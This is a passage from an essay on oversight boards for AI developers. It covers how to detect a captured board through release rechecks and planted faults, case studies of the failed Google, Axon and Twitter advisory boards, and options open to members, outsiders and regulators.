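Rechecking approved releases is the best way to tell a captured board from a strict one with a careful developer. In the table, their records over 20 reviews are almost the same (82% and 72%), but the chance that a recheck finds a serious flaw is 85% for the captured board and 8% for the strict one. Real testers will miss some flaws, especially kinds nobody has thought of. For example, a recheck of the cyberattack monitor would have found nothing wrong before someone tried splitting attacks across several requests. Testing 20 old models thoroughly would also be expensive, so the assessor might start with the releases the developer was in the greatest hurry to ship.

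The developer's engineering records can show why it made a repair. If engineers often fixed a fault shortly before submitting a file and wrote that the board would ask about it, the board is probably having an effect. The assessor can also compare work that the board reviews with similar work that it doesn't. A developer that is careful only because of the board should have more flaws in the unreviewed work. If both are equally good, the developer may be careful even without the board, and the board could be captured but not yet have harmed anyone.

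A regulator could test the board by planting a known fault in a file the board reviews, with the developer's help, and removing it before any release. Members should know that this may happen but not when. Catching eight faults out of ten would be reassuring about their skill but less so about their willingness to oppose the developer, because rejecting a planted fault does the developer no harm and members may guess that a file is a test.

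### Three boards that failed without being captured

Well-known failures of technology companies' advisory boards mostly had other causes, and an assessor who calls them all capture will recommend the wrong repair.

**Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council** lasted nine days. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced on 26 March that eight outside experts would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a report on their discussions. Within a week, one of the eight had declined to serve, according to Time. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that they objected to her comments about transgender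 people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. Appointing a drone company's chief executive also revived a staff argument about military uses of AI. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

Google's council did not last long enough for anyone to capture it. The company chose members whom many of its employees would not accept, though a council without conservatives might have drawn complaints from others. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing candidates' names and inviting objections before appointing anyone.

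Axon's AI Ethics Board had worked for about four years with the company, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon had followed some important advice, including a 2019 recommendation not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. On 2 June, soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other public places. It had never consulted the board about that use. Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known they were "advisory only" but that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

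Axon's board members opposed the drones but had no power to stop the announcement. A captured board would probably have endorsed them. The case also shows a weakness in counting adopted advice, because the company can reverse its decisions after the advisers leave. In December 2025 Axon began a trial of facial recognition on police cameras in Edmonton, Canada. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, criticised the trial for a lack of public debate and expert vetting, Sentinel Colorado reported.

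Twitter's Trust and Safety Council consisted of about 100 independent organisations that had advised the company since 2016 on problems such as hate speech and child exploitation, according to Michigan Public (2022). After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company repeatedly postponed the council's meetings. Three members resigned publicly on 8 December. Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before it was due to meet. Sixteen former members wrote in their *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that senior staff had assured them the work would continue. The council's good relationship with those staff did not protect it from a new owner. DeepMind Health's reviewers similarly lost their role in a reorganisation.

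| Problem | What an assessor would find | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Members have enough power and information but repeatedly favour the developer | None of these three | Change the influences on members, or the members themselves |
| Poor selection | Staff or the public reject members before the board does any work | Google | Open nominations and an outside appointer |
| Lack of power | Members object and the developer goes ahead | Axon | A delay power and a duty to consult |
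| Abolition | The developer stops holding meetings, then closes the board | Twitter | A charter that binds new owners, with notice before closure |

These problems can overlap. A board without power may start approving things because objecting seems pointless, and a poorly chosen board may be easier to capture. But captured boards are probably missing from any list of famous failures, because the developer has no reason to close a board that agrees with it and the members have no reason to resign.

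### What members can do

Recording a dissent is usually the easiest response for a member who thinks that colleagues are giving in. The member can write down what the evidence shows and what would have justified approval. The dissent may irritate the others and change nothing that day, but a later assessor can check it. Colleagues will soon stop reading the dissents of a member who objects to every decision.

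**A public statement** puts more pressure on the developer, but engineers may confide less in the member who makes it. It also has to come out quickly. Axon's board had just begun to write its public report on the drone trial when the company made its announcement. The former members published their full reasons in January 2023, seven months after resigning. A charter could let any two members publish a one-page statement within 48 hours, after the board's lawyer has removed dangerous details.

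Appealing to a regulator makes sense when board members suspect the developer is hiding something, because the regulator may be able to demand documents the board cannot get. The appeal can also stay confidential at first. However, the developer may see it as a betrayal, and the regulator may lack the staff to act before a release. The charter should let each member appeal individually, since a captured majority would vote against doing so.

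Board members who resign attract attention but lose their access and votes. The Axon members had valued seeing what the company was considering building. After they left, Axon paused the drone programme, but by April 2023 it was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought a Belgian drone maker. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the old board's recommendations had apparently disappeared from the company's website. An Axon executive vice president led the new advisory council, and its reports were not on the site. The resignations may still have slowed the project, since Axon had not shipped an armed drone to any customer by then.

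Board members can also suffer serious personal harm. Former members of Twitter's council wrote that the company's leaders had spread false claims about the council's role, which led to "huge levels of abuse" against the members who had resigned. A board's independent fund should pay for legal advice and security in such cases.

On a board with the power to delay a release, a member who resigns in protest can help the side they oppose. Suppose three of five members would vote to hold back the next model. If one of them resigns over the last model, the other two cannot order a delay unless an alternate takes the empty seat and agrees with them. Members should therefore try using the delay power and going to the regulator before they resign. If they still decide to resign, they should do so together and give their reasons.

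### What outsiders can do

Outsiders who cannot read the board's files still have some influence. Employees can protest, as they did at Google, customers can ask for proof of an outside assessment before they sign a contract, and shareholders can propose a vote. The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, asked others to support ending the development of armed drones and complained that the chief executive had not promised to follow the new advisory council's advice. Axon argued against the proposal. Shareholders who profit from fast releases may be reluctant to support such a proposal at an AI developer.

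**Replacing the board** is the most drastic response, and a developer could misuse it. A chief executive who dislikes a strict board could accuse it of being captured by activists and ask for a new one. The developer should therefore not be able to start the process. The charter could require an outside assessor to find that the board has been captured and the appeal panel to approve its replacement. The outside body that normally appoints members would then choose the new ones.

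The board also loses knowledge when its members are replaced. The outside body might replace three of the five members at once to change the majority, and the other two a year later if the assessor's evidence also covers them. The new majority should recheck the releases that the old board approved in its last year. These steps are worthwhile only if the evidence comes close to Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

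### Who oversees the board

The assessor that checks the board presumably needs oversight too, as would its own overseer, and so on, but each added layer has less to do. The assessor mostly checks conduct, such as whether files arrived on time and whether members with conflicts voted, so it needs much less technical knowledge than the board. It can hire a tester for the rechecks.

The regulator should choose the assessor, and the board's independent fund should pay. Like a board member, each assessor should serve only once. The assessment must be quick. GAO's audit of the OCC ran from April 2016 to January 2019, long enough for an AI developer to replace its models several times. Reviewing ten decisions and conducting 20 interviews might take three months.

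An assessor can usually only recommend changes. GAO made nine recommendations to the OCC, which agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three. The recommendations were still useful to Congress, which had asked for the audit and could change the law. A safety board's charter can require the board to answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, but that requirement cannot force a captured board to take the assessor seriously.

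Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". The law could let a regulator order an assessment of a safety board, read the files and require a recheck of a model the board approved. The regulator could also become too close to the industry, as the US Government Accountability Office feared the OCC, a bank regulator, might. But it answers to a legislature and the courts, and the developer cannot dissolve it.
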